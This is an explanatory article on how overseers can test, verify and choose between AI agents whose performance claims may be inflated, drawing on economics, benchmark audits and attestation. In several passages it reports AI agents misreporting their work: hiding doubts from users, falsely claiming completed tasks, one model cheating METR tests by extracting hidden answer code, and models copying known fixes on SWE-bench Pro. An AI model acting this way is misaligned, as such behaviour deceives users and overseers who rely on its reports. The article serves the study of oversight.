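Some agents questioned a tool's output in their written reasoning and even stated the correct answer, then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. A person who reads only the final report can't tell that the agent had doubts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of.

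The false statements in these tests were about documents, and an overseer might treat a sub-agent's account of its own work differently. But such an account is often harder to check, because general knowledge about Transformers doesn't help an overseer judge whether a sub-agent opened all forty files. In OverclaimBench, requiring sub-agents made incomplete reviews more likely to come with a misleading report. Repeated claims may be part of the reason, although that study didn't trace where the false statements came from.

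Newer models aren't always more sceptical of claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims that an action is authorised somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Claims about performance are different, but they also require a model to decide whether to take somebody's word.

Instructions can make an AI overseer more careful. When Yang and colleagues told agents to verify what their tools returned, the agents adopted fewer false claims from sub-agents, web searches and calculations, and stayed nearly as accurate when the tools were right. In the web searches, a "Low" reliability label also made every tested model less likely to adopt a false answer. AI overseers therefore respond to information about reliability, provided that someone other than the agent supplies it.

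## What can an overseer check before choosing?

An overseer can give each applicant some trial tasks with known answers, which is the most direct way to get evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

### How many trial tasks?

The number of tasks depends on how far apart the agents are. If two agents truly succeed on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of tasks, and each attempts *n* separate tasks, a standard approximation is

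$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equally good agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The gap is squared, so an overseer needs about four times as many tasks to detect half the difference. For the three code-review agents, with each planted bug as one task, the numbers are:

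| Agents compared | Tasks per agent to establish the difference | Risk of picking the worse agent with 20 tasks | The same with 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (85%) and A (60%) | 46 | 3% | Under 1% |
| C (78%) and A (60%) | 100 | 10% | 3% |
| B (85%) and C (78%) | 479 | 28% | 19% |

An overseer needs less evidence to choose an agent than to establish that two agents perform differently, because the mistake a 20-task test often leads to, hiring C instead of B, does little harm.

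Small tests are worse at estimating how good the winner is. Suppose ten agents all succeed 75% of the time and each attempts 46 tasks. The best score among them will be about 85% on average, purely by luck. An overseer who needs to know how far to trust the winner should test it again on new tasks.

The test results also provide little evidence about rare disasters. An agent that passes all 46 tasks could still fail about 6% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the overseer would need 299 tasks without a failure. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but bugs that one engineer planted in one program may all suit the same agent.

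The tasks must also be new to the agent. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company dropped a widely used public coding test because improved scores increasingly reflected how much of the test the models had seen in training. An overseer can write private tasks, but the provider sees every task its agent receives, so private tasks also become less useful as they are used.

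### When a weak agent can't afford to pass

A test can also discourage weak agents from applying. Mittal models this with two types of provider, strong and weak. The gain from overclaiming, *g*, is what a weak provider earns if overseers take it for a strong one. A strong provider pays $c_H$ to earn a credential, and a weak one pays *c* more than that. Mittal proves that the credential separates the two types when

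$$c_H \le g \quad\text{and}\quad c > g - c_H.$$

The first condition makes the credential worthwhile for strong providers, and the second makes it too expensive for weak ones. If strong providers can earn it for free, providers do better by being honest once *c* exceeds *g*.

Mittal takes the extra cost as given, but it could come from retaking a test. Suppose a provider pays $2 per task for a ten-task test, must get nine right, and can retry as often as it likes. B passes 54% of the time, so it pays about $37 on average for the credential. A passes less than 5% of the time and pays about $430 on average, so it has no reason to seek a credential worth less than that. If the test instead had 46 tasks, still at $2 each, and a pass mark of 36, B would pay about $100 and A about $13,000.

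The extra cost disappears if retakes are free or if A's provider can have a stronger model take the test, and it is small if the test is short. According to Mittal, screening takes at most one extra trial task for each new pairing of provider and task, but A would pass a single task 60% of the time. If half the applicants were like A and half like B, one correct answer would raise the chance that an applicant is like B from 50% to only 59%.

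Mittal also ran a simulation in which weak providers succeeded 55% of the time and strong ones 92%. Overclaiming collapsed once *c* passed *g*, as the proof predicts. Mittal acknowledges that the simulation only illustrates the proof, because it involved no language models and he set every provider's reliability himself. Nobody has yet measured *c* or *g* in a real market for agents.

### Why silence becomes suspicious

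Agents may already have test results, which the overseer could invite them to show. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate 1981 articles why an agent that can prove its quality for free will usually do so, even if nobody requires it.

Suppose A, B and C all hold trustworthy results, and an overseer pays each agent $1 for every percentage point it expects from that agent. If nobody showed results, each would earn the average of about $74. B would do better by showing its 85%. The overseer would then pay the two silent agents $69 each, so C would show its 78%. Only A would still be silent, and the overseer would infer that it finds 60%. Economists call this unravelling, although it differs from Akerlof's market, where the good sellers leave instead of revealing themselves.

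Unravelling stops early if results are expensive to produce. If they cost $10 each, B would still publish, but C would stay silent because it would spend $10 to raise its price by $9. The overseer also has to know that results exist. A new agent may be silent because nobody has tested it, and treating it like A would be unfair and possibly a mistake. Finally, the overseer must draw the sceptical conclusion from silence, which an AI overseer that reads descriptions literally may not do.

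A provider can also show its good results and hide the rest. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) points out that unravelling doesn't apply when agents can reveal only part of what they know. The study tested this situation with 192 people in Nottingham.

### Who should choose the evidence?

In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9. The hand was good if the numbers totaled at least 11. The sender made a claim about both cards, and the receiver saw one card before accepting or rejecting the hand. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. Receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. In one version of the game the receiver picked which card to see, and in the other the sender did.

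Senders described bad hands truthfully less than 20% of the time in both versions. When senders chose which card to reveal, they showed the higher one in 96% of the cases where they claimed a good hand. When receivers chose which card to check, they picked the one with the higher claimed value only 65% of the time. Receivers judged the hand correctly 78.2% of the time when they picked the card and 76.7% when the sender did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rejecting every hand would have been correct 56.2% of the time.

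For the published version of their study, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) added a treatment in which receivers saw no card. They found that evidence helps receivers and, again, that receivers lose nothing by letting the sender choose it.

Receivers could have gained more from a better rule than from controlling the evidence. The best simple rule was to check the higher claim and accept only if the claim was true, the card was at least 7, and the claimed total was at least 11. It works because 73% of hands with a 7 or higher were good, compared with 8% of the others. Against the senders' actual behaviour, it would have been correct 84.8% of the time, within half a percentage point of the best possible response. When senders chose the card, the corresponding rule would have been correct 82.2% of the time.

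A claim that only just meets the requirement also deserves extra suspicion. By the paper's counts, in the version where receivers chose, 27% of hands were good when the sender claimed a total of exactly 11, compared with 65% when the sender claimed more.

An overseer can let a provider pick which of two results to show, as long as it remembers that the hidden one is probably worse. It learns much less if the provider has many to pick from. For example, when senders choose which card to show, 56% of those with two cards can show a 7 or better, but 98% could if they had ten. If a provider has results from dozens of tests, the overseer should name the test it wants to see.

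### Checking only the claims that matter

If each check costs money, the overseer can save by deciding in advance when to check. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives the best way to do this when every agent wants the job, each knows its own value to the overseer, and the overseer can't use payments to encourage honesty.

Under the favoured-agent rule, the overseer picks one agent to favour and sets a threshold. If every other agent's claim, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the overseer hires the favoured agent without checking. Otherwise, the overseer checks the agent whose claim is highest after subtracting that cost, and hires it if the claim is true.

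For example, suppose two agents are each equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the overseer, and a check costs $8. The best threshold depends on the value *t*\* that solves

$$\mathbb{E}[t] = \mathbb{E}[\max(t,\,t^*)] - c,$$

where *t* is the favoured agent's value and *c* is the cost of a check. The left side is what the overseer expects if it hires the favoured agent unchecked. The right side is what it expects if it pays for a check and can fall back on a rival worth *t*\*. Here *t*\* is $40, because both sides then equal $50.

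So the overseer hires agent 1 without a check if agent 2 claims less than $40. If agent 2 claims more, the overseer checks whichever agent made the higher claim.

| Rule | Share of jobs with a check | Average value after checking costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0% | $50.00 |
| Always check the higher claim | 100% | $58.67 |
| Favoured-agent rule | 60% | $60.80 |
| Know both values for free | 0% | $66.67 |

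Under this rule, neither agent gains by lying, so the overseer can believe claims that it never checks. If agent 2 is worth $35 and claims $60, it can win only after a check, which would expose the lie. If agent 2 claims less than $40, agent 1 gets the job no matter what it claims. If agent 2 claims more, agent 1 can win only if a check confirms its claim.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no rule does better than this one under their assumptions. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simpler proof that the best rule uses a threshold. The rule can still choose the less valuable agent. For example, if agent 2 is worth $39 and agent 1 is worth $5, agent 1 gets the job.

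Other things being equal, the overseer should favour the agent that costs more to check, because it checks the favoured agent least often. The favoured agent therefore isn't necessarily the one most likely to be good. If a check on agent 1 cost $18 instead of $8, the threshold for its rival's claim would rise from $40 to $50. Being favoured never leaves an agent worse off, so a provider has a reason to make its agent expensive to check. An overseer could counter this by charging providers for the extra cost, but the model excludes payments.

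The rule also requires the overseer to commit to following it. Once agents tell the truth, the overseer could save $8 by skipping the check, and agents that foresaw this would start exaggerating again. Commitment may be easier with an automated router than with a human overseer, because the router's owner can publish the rule and implement it in code.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI agents badly. The first is that a check reveals an agent's value perfectly, whereas a 20-task test is often wrong about close competitors. The second is that agents know their own value. An agent as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was about its coding would trigger a check whenever it applied, even if it wasn't trying to mislead.

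Sometimes an overseer can check an agent's claim only after giving it the job, and can punish a false claim only mildly. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) find the best way to choose in this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. With many similar applicants, the overseer should shortlist everyone who claims to be above a threshold, add a fraction of those who don't, and pick from the shortlist at random. With few applicants, the overseer should choose the highest claim but limit how high or low claims can go. Both rules reduce what an agent can gain from an extreme claim, which matters when the penalty is too small to deter such a claim.

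### Signed results and cryptographic proofs

Testing B against C properly takes nearly a thousand runs, which is a lot for one overseer. If a thousand overseers shared the result, that would be about one run per overseer. An independent tester could run the tests once and sign a statement of each agent's results for all the overseers to use.

The overseers would then have to trust the tester. Mittal therefore wants testers to publish the test they ran, the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) and a signed transcript, so that anyone could repeat the work. A tester could post a bond, which would go to any overseer harmed by an inflated result. Overseers could also compare a tester's predictions with their own results. Mittal concedes that a provider and a tester can still profit from colluding for a while, and that repeating a test exposes invented results but not a biased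 choice of tasks. No one else can repeat a test that must stay secret, though secrecy is the best protection against agents that have seen the tasks before.

Special hardware can help with secret tests. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that protects the code and data inside it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes *remote attestation* as a way for someone elsewhere to obtain cryptographic proof that specific, unmodified code is running there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) uses this to run evaluations. The model's provider and the auditor load the model, the test code and the test data into the sealed area. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, and a public registry publishes it. This lets the auditor test the model without the provider having to reveal it or the auditor having to reveal the questions.

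The signature proves that this model got this score on this test. An overseer also needs proof that the agent answering its request is the one that took the test. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes how to provide that proof. The audit records a hash of the tested agent's code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and the agent answering the request proves that its own code has the same hash. This would stop a provider from using a stronger model to take the test.

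But the fingerprint must cover everything that affects performance. If the sealed code calls a model on another company's servers, the fingerprint won't change when that company replaces the model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an agent with attested code can still acquire new tools without telling anyone. The paper proposes certificates that also list an agent's skills. Providers could attach these certificates to A2A agent cards through an optional field.

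Zero-knowledge proofs offer a similar guarantee without special hardware. They prove mathematically that a computation ran correctly while keeping its inputs and the model private. Their main drawback is the computation they require. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reports that they add about 120 seconds per interaction and recommends them for high-stakes uses such as financial settlement. For a code review with 200 interactions, generating the proofs one after another would take more than six hours. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the computation as still prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers). The two assessments may differ because the amount of computation depends heavily on the model's design and the length of the text.

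In 2026, an overseer can realistically ask for a hardware-signed result from a test run, but not for a mathematical proof of each answer from a large model. Either would establish only that a particular program ran, not that the test was a good measure of performance.

### When the measured score is wrong

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

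| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Only five of the test's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The same article gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. An overseer would therefore rank GPT-5.6 Sol below Mythos Preview if they counted cheating as failure, and probably above it if they didn't.

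It makes sense for most overseers to count cheating as failure, since an agent that cheats on a test may also cheat on the job. But the resulting figure can understate what the model could do by honest means, so METR couldn't settle the question by choosing one method. Although METR is an independent tester, it relied partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of its rivals.

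METR was also less independent than an overseer might assume. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Even when agents don't cheat, the test may grade them wrongly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined SWE-bench Pro, a coding test that the company had recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI investigators and a researcher then judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates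 that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

The faults can lower or raise scores. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the instructions, and some instructions are incomplete or misleading. Other tests are so lax that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged laxness to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, which leaves about a quarter of tasks with faults that should mostly make agents fail. Yet the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so at least some models must have passed tasks of this kind, either by guessing the missing details or by having seen them before.

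OpenAI competes on SWE-bench Pro, so an outside check of its audit is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent review of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's 30%, but OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, found that in many successful runs on the test, the model had looked up the known fix in the project's history or on the web. Scores for one leading model fell sharply when Cursor blocked both. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test over copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

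Copying and prior exposure can distort the ranking of agents because they favour the agent that is best at finding an existing answer, and an overseer's own code usually has none to find. Faults that affected all agents equally would do an overseer little harm, because the ranking would stay the same.

An overseer can check how an agent got its score if the tester saved records of the runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which is unrelated to Mittal's proposal despite the name, describes an audit that uses such records. The audit checks whether a result can be reproduced, whether the agent did the work that produced it, whether the agent's report was honest, and whether the test's own grader supports the score. It covered 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called ALE and 66 from Terminal-Bench. The auditors could not trace some passing results to any computation, and in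 other cases the grader gave zero when they reran it on the saved output. Agents with high scores and agents with low scores alike falsely claimed to have completed tasks. Far fewer results passed all four checks than the original scores suggested.

An audit takes less work than a new test because the auditors mostly reuse existing files. An overseer that relies on published scores should also ask for the records, and should treat a tester's refusal to share them much as it would treat an agent's silence.

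### When the agent changes after the test

If a provider silently replaces the model after a sound test, a signature on the old result will still verify.

The thirty-day limit in Mittal's sketch of an advertisement doesn't solve this, because a provider that swaps the model in the first week still gets most of the benefit. Mittal would also cancel a result early if the version changes, but then either the provider must announce the change or the hardware must detect a different fingerprint. Both approaches burden honest providers, since one that improves its agent every week would need a new test every week.

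Overseers without such hardware can keep mixing tasks with known answers into an agent's ordinary work. If B's success rate fell from 85% to 60%, an overseer that knew the old rate well would need about 20 of these tasks for an 80% chance of noticing. If the rate fell to 78%, the overseer would need about 180. If one job in every twenty is a known-answer task, the overseer would need roughly 400 jobs for the same chance of noticing the large drop and 3,600 for the small one.

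## How can results be fed back into the next choice?

An overseer can use the result of an agent's last job when assigning the next one. The result has to come from the overseer's own check, because agents often report success on work they haven't finished. After enough checked results, the agent's original claim about its performance hardly matters.

### Updating on results

Suppose that agents A, B and C now fix bugs instead of finding them, and the overseer can test whether each fix works. Their claimed and true success rates are the same as before: 95% and 60% for A, 88% and 85% for B, and 80% and 78% for C. The overseer can treat each claim as if it were the result of a few earlier jobs. If it gives a claim *m* the weight of *w* jobs and then sees *s* successes in *n* real ones, its estimate of the success rate is

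$$\frac{wm+s}{w+n}.$$

This is the standard Bayesian update for a success rate. With *w* = 4, a failure on B's first job lowers its estimate from 88% to 70%. After 170 successes in 200 jobs, one more failure would lower it by only 0.4 percentage points. The formula can help human overseers avoid overreacting to a single failure, since Tomašev and colleagues note that people can quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error.

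If the overseer always picks the agent with the highest estimate, A gets the first job. There is a 92% chance that A fails at least once in the first five jobs, and its first failure in that span puts it behind B. If the overseer gave claims the weight of 100 jobs instead of four, A would typically keep the work for about 25 jobs.

An overseer who always picks the agent with the highest estimate can also drop a good agent too soon. If B fails its first job, the overseer may settle on C. Once C has succeeded in 39 of 50 jobs, its estimate is 78%, so B, still at 70%, gets no more work. But B's estimate rests on a single job and a lightly weighted claim, and there is still about a 40% chance that B is better than C. Under Thompson sampling, each agent's chance of getting the next job equals the probability that it is the best agent. B would then get about 40% of the jobs that now go to C, and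 its share would rise if it did well.

### The cost of trying a newcomer

Trying an unknown agent means accepting some failures that a known agent would have avoided. Suppose the overseer knows that C succeeds 78% of the time, and an unknown agent is equally likely to be as good as B or as bad as A. The unknown agent's expected success rate is 72.5%, so giving it 20 trial jobs would produce about 1.1 fewer successes, on average, than giving them to C.

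After the trial, the overseer should switch if the newcomer succeeded at least 16 times. A newcomer like B reaches 16 successes 83% of the time, and one like A 5% of the time. Even allowing for wrongly switching and wrongly staying, the trial raises the success rate on later jobs by about 2.4 percentage points on average, which makes up for the successes lost during the trial after another 45 jobs. An overseer with fewer than about 65 jobs to assign should stay with C. If a failure would do irreversible damage, the overseer should try newcomers on test tasks instead of real jobs.

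### How large a penalty must be

Providers might not make false claims at all if doing so cost them money. Suppose a false claim gains the provider *g*, the overseer checks claims with probability *p*, and a provider that is caught pays *F*. Honesty is the better choice if

$$pF \ge g.$$

If a false claim earns the provider $100 and the overseer checks one claim in 20, the penalty must be at least $2,000 to cancel out the expected gain. If the provider only has to give back the $100, the overseer must check every claim.

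Checks also make mistakes. If a check catches 90% of false claims but also wrongly flags 2% of true ones, the penalty has to rise to about $2,270, and honest providers lose about $2.27 per claim on average. Making checks rarer and penalties larger leaves this average unchanged but concentrates the loss on a few unlucky providers. Mistakes are likely with performance claims, because even a truthful agent sometimes fails.

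The overseer can save on checks by concentrating them on high claims. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider an overseer that pays each agent in proportion to its ability. It sets a cutoff γ and audits an agent that claims a higher rate *t* with probability

$$\frac{t-\gamma}{t+\xi},$$

where ξ is the largest fine it can impose. Agents that claim γ or less get paid as if their rate were γ, without an audit.

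Suppose the cutoff is 60% and the overseer can't fine agents but can refuse to pay one that lied. It audits B 29% of the time, C 23% of the time and A never. If A claimed 95%, the overseer would audit it 37% of the time and withhold its pay each time. A would then earn an average of 63% of 95, or about 60, which is the same as it earns by telling the truth. All three agents receive what they deserve, and the overseer audits fewer than one in five agents on average.

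This works so well because no agent is worse than the cutoff. Meir and colleagues calculate from real scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, that auditing 20% of students would keep average over-grading below 5% of the grade. However, the rule assumes an audit reveals ability exactly. For audits that give only a noisy score, the best rules they found did worse on the SAT data, even with large fines.

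### When penalties are limited

Competition for a single job makes lying harder to deter. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model of checks after hiring, the overseer can take away only a fraction *c* of what a lying winner gained. If the job went to the applicant with the highest claim, every applicant would claim the maximum despite the penalty, because an honest weak applicant would almost never win.

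The overseer therefore has to give honest weak applicants some chance. With enough applicants, the best rule is the random shortlist described earlier. It works like a lottery in which everyone above the threshold gets one ticket and everyone below it gets 1 − *c* of a ticket. A weak applicant that lies gets a full ticket but keeps only 1 − *c* of the prize, so it gains nothing. If applicants are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's formula gives these results:

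| Share of the prize lost for lying | Tickets for an applicant below the threshold | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $50 |
| 20% | 0.8 | $53 |
| 50% | 0.5 | $59 |
| 90% | 0.1 | $76 |

Two applicants are enough to reach the figures for 20% and 50%, and six are enough for 90%. More applicants wouldn't help. An overseer that knew the true values of six applicants would average about $86.

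The fraction *c* also depends on how often the overseer finds out the truth. If the overseer can reclaim the whole prize but discovers only half of all lies, *c* is 50%. So even a full refund achieves little if the overseer rarely learns how good the work was.

### Who pays when the agent is a model?

A penalty changes an agent's claims only if it affects someone who can change them. The provider is the obvious party to penalize because it writes the agent's card and collects the fee, but the overseer must first know who the provider is. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that an agent may enter a market only after its cryptographic identity is tied to its owner's verified legal identity. It also proposes a bond that goes to the harmed party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently.

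A sincerely overconfident agent might keep its bond under such a rule. The overseer can avoid judging fault by paying only for fixes that work. In the market example where B's work was worth $85 and cost $80 to produce, B left because overseers paid every agent $74. If they paid $100 for each success and nothing for a failure, B would earn an average of $85 and could stay, while A would earn an average of $60 whatever it claimed.

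Charging the agent's own budget is less promising, since falling sales alone barely changed what language-model sellers claimed in experiments by Yang and colleagues. Developers could also reward models in later training for claims that turn out to be accurate, if they had the overseer's results. But punishing only the false claims that someone caught might teach a model to make claims that are harder to check.

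### Reputation penalties based on complaints

A marketplace often can't check sellers' work and sees only the complaints. In Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, these came mainly from misled customers, but some satisfied customers complained by mistake. The researchers designed a rule called CARP to allow for this. If *D* is a seller's complaint rate and *r* is its reputation from 0 to 1, each round lowers the reputation by

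$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau),$$

where *c* now sets the overall severity. The allowance τ protects honest sellers. About 5% of satisfied customers complained by mistake, and complaints counted only above 7.5%.

The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with higher ratings. Yang and colleagues assumed that customers question trusted sellers less, so that a lie by a seller with no stars is 4.6 times as likely to draw a complaint as the same lie by a five-star seller. Without the factor, the most trusted sellers would risk the least by lying.

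The researchers compared CARP with other rules in markets of 30 sellers over five rounds, repeated 30 times:

| Rule | Sales kept by honest sellers |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Penalty for every complaint | 91% |
| Average over the seller's whole record | 96% |
| Average that favours recent complaints | 96% |
| CARP without the allowance | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

With all four language models tested, CARP also gave the best balance between protecting customers and sparing honest sellers. The 100% is less impressive because the researchers set the allowance above the rate of mistaken complaints. They also assumed, rather than measured, how much less customers complain about trusted sellers. Every seller in this comparison received the note about its reputation that had made models more honest, so the results don't show how well CARP works without the note.

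Yang and colleagues told models to exploit the allowance, and the models did so clumsily. They invented 47% to 77% of the features they added, lost their reputations, and misled 24% to 35% of customers. A perfectly calculating seller would have stayed just below the allowance and misled about 2% of customers.

The rule fails if misled customers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. This could easily happen with code review, because a customer who never discovers a missed bug has no reason to complain.

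### New names and fake customers

A provider with a bad record can also start again under a new name. If the overseer picks the agent with the highest estimate and believes newcomers' claims even a little, A's provider can re-register after every failure and claim 95% again. The overseer's estimate for A will then always be higher than its estimates for B and C, so A will get every job despite being the worst of the three.

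*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how a community is harmed when its members can easily take new names. Players are paired at random, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. When names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by punishing known cheats. When players can change names freely, newcomers have to "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them some of the time, which makes it unattractive to cheat and return under a new name.

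The loss is about 5% of the gains from cooperation if players stay ten rounds on average, and 14% if they stay four. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does significantly better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. The overseer could apply dues by starting every newcomer at a low estimate, whatever it claims.

A registration fee could replace the dues. A's names would last 2.5 jobs on average before the first failure, so a fee above the profit on 2.5 jobs would make the trick unprofitable. The fee would also keep out an honest provider that expected only one or two jobs. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person a single permanent pseudonym per community, and they describe a cryptographic method that prevents even the intermediary from linking pseudonyms to people.

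Providers can also use extra names to praise themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities and has them endorse it (a Sybil attack). The proposed remedy is again to tie every identity to a verified owner, but that wouldn't stop separate companies from agreeing to praise each other's agents.

This kind of self-praise already occurs under ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording their reputations on blockchains. The standard blocks reviews from the agent's own on-chain identity, but according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an operator can get around this by funding a new wallet and posting the review from there. When the researchers removed suspected Sybil reviews, the main effect was to make many agents' scores disappear rather than change, because those agents had no valid reviews left.

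An overseer can limit such attacks by counting only trust that reaches it through parties it already knows. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much trust each link between two agents can carry. A thousand fake customers connected to the overseer through one $5 link can add no more than $5 of trust in total.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to 66 million agent payments worth $6.1 million. In simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, making it about 23 times harder than under a standard rule based on similarity. But the payments averaged only nine cents, and a payment doesn't show that the work was correct.

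### Established agents and outdated records

Even an honest reputation system can protect established agents from better newcomers. Suppose 20 overseers each have 50 jobs to assign, too few for any one of them to justify a 20-job trial of the newcomer from the earlier example. If one overseer ran the trial and shared the results, the group could expect about 23 more successes over the 1,000 jobs. But each overseer would prefer to let another run the trial, so the newcomer may never get one. The platform could solve this by paying for the trial.

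Records also become misleading when a provider changes the model behind an agent. If B has succeeded in 170 of 200 jobs and its success rate then drops to 60%, its estimated rate will stay above C's 78% for about another 80 jobs.

The overseer can notice sooner by giving older results less weight. If each result counts 5% less than the one after it, the estimate for B will typically fall below 78% after seven jobs. But even if nothing had changed, bad luck would put the estimate below 78% about 11% of the time. Giving older results less weight also helps agents that deserved their bad reputation, because they can win back trust by behaving well for a while. If the overseer knows when the model changed, it can avoid this compromise by starting a new record for each version.

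### Comparing finished work

The overseer could also give the same job to several agents and compare the results. This can show how good the agents are even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose A and B review code that contains 100 bugs, but the overseer doesn't know the total. The overseer confirms that A found 60 bugs and B found 85, with 51 found by both. A therefore found 51 of B's 85 bugs, or 60%, which matches A's true rate of 60 out of 100.

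The method assumes that A's chance of finding a bug doesn't depend on whether B found it, but agents built on the same model may miss the same bugs. If A and B had found 58 bugs in common, A would appear to find 68% of all bugs, and the overseer would estimate that the code contained 88 bugs instead of 100.

If the overseer can use only one result, it must pick the best. In Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, three small language models each generated several answers to a maths problem and submitted one. Another small model, the principal, ranked the submissions. Over as many as 20 rounds, the agents became more likely to submit answers that the principal ranked highly and that they had often generated themselves. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three sets of maths problems:

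| Problems | Average agent alone | Best agent alone | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 29.6 | 30.4 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 57.6 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 22.2 | 23.9 | 24.6 |

On the first two sets, ALIGN beat the best single agent by about four points, and the overseer didn't need to know which agent that was. But each problem required 48 searches, 16 per agent, plus the ranking. Using *rStar*, an existing method, to choose among answers solved 33.0% of the MATH problems, so ALIGN's rounds of competition added less than two points there.

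Zhu and colleagues also prove that several agents serve the principal at least as well as one agent with the same total number of candidate answers. The proof assumes that the agents are equally capable and that their preferences aren't opposed to the principal's. Rival providers may meet neither condition. If one agent is much stronger than the others and has different aims, it can submit poor answers that the principal still has to accept.

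The principal solved only 10% of the MATH problems alone, which suggests that an overseer can pick out good answers it couldn't have produced. How much this helps depends on how well the overseer judges. Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other. Exactly one of them is right in 42% of cases. An overseer that picks the right answer in 80% of those cases will be right 83% of the time overall. If it can only guess, it will be right 70% of the time, no more often than if it had used one agent. If the wrong answers are more persuasive and it picks the right one only 40% of the time, its overall accuracy falls to 66%.
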